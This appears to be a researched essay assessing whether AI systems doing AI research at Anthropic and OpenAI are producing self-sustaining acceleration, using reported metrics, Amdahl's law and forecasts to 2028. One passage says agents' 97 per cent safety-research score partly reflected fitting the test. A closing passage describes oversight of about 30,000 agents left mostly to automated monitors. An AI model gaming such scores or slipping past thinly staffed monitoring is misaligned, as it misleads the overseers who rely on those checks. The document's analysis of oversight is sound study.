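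| With computing power fixed, each doubling takes far more than twice the research | Little change | Weaker |
| AI takes over more of the research and progress speeds up | Little change at first | Stronger |

Researchers can test the first claim directly on any model they have access to. The second claim is harder to test because r may change as AI improves, so even a good measurement of r today would not settle what happens after another ten doublings.

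The value of r also affects how long a reassuring test result stays useful. The laboratory trial with novices took more than a year to set up and run. If AI did all the research, r were 2, and the first doubling took a month, software would improve a thousandfold in less than a third of the time the trial took.

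## AI systems that do AI research

Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on their use of AI models in their own research. Most of these figures measure how much work the models do, and very few measure whether that work speeds up the development of better models, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure counts only the lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and it is probably a little low because the tracing has gaps and ordinary programs produced some of the other lines. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly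 overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines ignores quality.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same program, which trains a small AI system, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original program leaves, so this result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train Claude 52 times faster. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can be made at most twice as fast.

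In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, but had not reached AL5 in any area.

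Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that AI companies have no standard method for such measurements and that having AI systems evaluate AI work is risky. The rise since February is probably too large to be an artefact of measurement, but the 26 per cent figure is less exact than it looks. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the index the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. This is a slight overstatement, because the index measures who does the work, not how fast the models improve.

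OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached a goal, set in 2025, of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measuring. It also reports that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, which assumes human direction, but it makes the announcement sound less impressive.

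By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a member of the research staff worked. This figure measures running time, so an hour in which an agent makes no progress counts as much as an hour in which it finds a serious bug.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

At both companies, the models mostly carry out research that people have chosen. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

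Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in research. Its staff collected 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The suggestions from the best model of November 2025 were judged better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview in April 2026 were judged better 64 per cent of the time.

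Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the results don't show that Mythos Preview had better judgement than they did. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is still informative because both models faced the same test.

In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor and 100 per cent if it did as well as a model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves,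 though people chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, which suggests that some of the 97 per cent came from fitting the particular test.

### Why faster work can bring only slightly faster progress

In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. The model writes four fifths of the code, but the parts of a project that AI doesn't speed up limit how fast the whole project can go, as Thorstad pointed out.

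Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 of those days' work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days. The other 20 days, which people spend choosing the question, waiting for experiments and deciding what the results mean, stay the same. The project takes 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole goes

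1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | How much faster that share goes | How much faster the whole goes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 1,000 times | 5.0 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 6.9 times |

If writing code took up a quarter of research time and engineers now did it eight times faster, research as a whole would go only 1.3 times faster. Anthropic's engineers already produce so much code that checking it has become a bottleneck.

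Some of the extra output also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In an earlier study, Anthropic found that 27 per cent of the work its staff did with Claude was of this kind, such as making convenient tools for displaying data. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not bring the next model four years closer, because no company would have spent four years of an engineer's time on them.

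Computing power is another limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training leading models, and computing made up much of the rest. Under a common rule in economics, if a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1 per cent increase in an input that takes a third of the budget raises output by about a third of 1 per cent. By that rule, if every researcher did four times as much work with the same computers, total research effort would rise by a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. So even a fourfold gain for each researcher is compatible with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling.

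These calculations are less reassuring about the future. In the table, extending AI's help from 80 to 95 per cent of the work nearly doubles the overall speed, even though AI is no faster at the tasks it already did. If models learned to do the last few tasks that delay the rest, progress could speed up quite suddenly after years in which the headline figures seemed to make little difference.

### Do researchers know how much AI helps them?

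In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams on how their output with Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without any AI model. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and forbidden for others. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the measured slowdown is out of date, but people may still misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

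METR found it harder to repeat the trial later, because many programmers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Their reluctance suggests that the tools had become more useful, but it also removed from the trial some of the tasks on which AI would have helped most. In METR's survey of technical workers in May 2026, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, warns that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

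OpenAI's data on real tasks from its own research are also inconclusive. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam reads the results as flat, while OpenAI says that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Researchers may have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress, but the charts alone don't show how much.

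### Two research papers by agents

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no automatic score. The questions came from two teams that had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of access to Claude Opus 4.8, and separate credits for running experiments. The two teams then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

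Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired faulty computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. This surprised most of the collaborators Kirgis's team had surveyed beforehand. The authors also thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own.

The agents responded badly when those ideas failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, found that none worked well on small artificial examples, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method was available. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, which raised many of the complaints that the human authors later made. The agents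 added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, in case their own software had limited Claude's performance. Sol found better data, but it also failed to make an original contribution, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

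The study covered only two research questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores were so low that grading bias probably doesn't explain them. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. Later models may do better.

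Anthropic's agents had reached 97 per cent on a question that sounds just as difficult. The important difference is probably that Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, much as models doing mathematics have a proof checker, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

How much a model's poor judgement matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that new ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude does well. If Anthropic is right, a model with poor judgement could still speed up most of the work. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the research at leading companies is open-ended. Even so, someone has to choose among the thousands of small improvements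 a company could try, and each wrong choice uses computing power that could have gone to another experiment.

### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

A feedback loop between AI and AI research doesn't have to run away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the existence of such a loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress in AI would keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, it happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

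(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability per unit of efficiency)

The first number is r from the earlier growth model. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because AI software efficiency and the research that goes into it have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score. The third number is about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the ECI.

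The second number then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to stop the next doubling from taking longer than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If Anthropic's researchers now do four times as much work, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9 per cent. They would have to do more than nine times as much to reach the threshold. The team concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

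The threshold depends on how fast software has been improving, so the margin is smaller than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency has risen tenfold a year, counting all stages of training. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated gain of 9 per cent.

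But 9 per cent is probably too high. The calculation assumes that the staff's own estimate is accurate and leaves out the part of research that depends on computing power. If quadrupling each person's work multiplies total research effort by only 1.6, the gain per point is about 3 per cent, which is below both thresholds. However, all of these figures are averages since early 2025, and the latest few points have probably helped researchers more than the first few did. It is therefore more likely than not that feedback can't yet sustain itself, but the data are too poor for much confidence. Cunningham's team found no public figures on how much AI companies spend on running models for research.

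Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last, because some improvements to AI software work only with more computing power. As an extreme case, suppose capability equals computing power multiplied by either computing power or algorithm quality, whichever is smaller. With computing power fixed at 10, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power.

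The acceleration might also be narrow. Models could become extremely good at making AI software efficient, and at other tasks that a program can check, without improving much at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. That would be less reassuring about cyberattacks than about jobs in general, because software is one of the areas they expect to improve fastest.

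### Forecasts for 2028

Several forecasts from people close to the companies fall in 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision than the intern needs. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In September, more than 20 researchers, including Clark, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a joint paper on the subject. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, the paper says that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months.

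The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Clark also co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, Pachocki works for the company that set the March target, and all of these people have seen much the same data.

Such dates can shift by more than a year depending on the assumed trend. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, or roughly five doublings from the 16-hour tasks that Mythos Preview could complete half the time in March 2026. If the time horizon doubles every four months, models reach 500 hours in late 2027. If it doubles every seven months, as it did on average from 2019, they reach it in early 2029. Both dates are for tasks that a program can score, and a model would still fail half of them. They are weak evidence of when a model could answer the questions that Kirgis's team set.

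Independent forecasters were more cautious, though they answered a different question. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely it was that effective computing power, which rises with more chips and better software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Most of the evidence on AI-led research has appeared since then, so they might give higher figures now. They might also agree with Clark about automation but expect shortages of computing power to prevent such an acceleration.

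Sceptics more often give reasons for delay than dates. Cunningham and colleagues list several, including limited computing power and data, and the tendency of automated improvements to run out once the easy ones have been made. Politics may also slow progress, as local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic takes the possibility of a stall seriously but considers it unlikely. It expects people to keep setting the direction while AI does a growing share of the other work, and it considers full self-improvement plausible but not inevitable.

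### How near is the sceptics' condition?

Meelis Kull's condition, that AI systems improve their own code, has already been met in a literal sense, since Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, which develops it. But Kull was describing a process that might produce a superintelligence, and what the companies report falls well short of that process. People still choose the goals, and Anthropic has found no area of its research that Claude runs entirely by itself.

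Full automation of AI research would be a poor warning sign, because most of the acceleration might already have happened by then. METR criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

People can also lose some control over the work before then. In August, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. People look at about 50 of the most serious cases. This may be a sensible way to supervise so many agents, but it leaves most of the monitoring to other AI systems.

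A better test of the sceptics' condition is whether each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner without more people or chips. On the best public estimate, present models don't pass this test. They mainly lack the judgement to choose promising questions and abandon bad ones. The share of research Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so models may acquire this judgement soon. They still have some way to go if the 15 per cent threshold is right, but may be close if the lower one is, and only the companies have the data to tell which.
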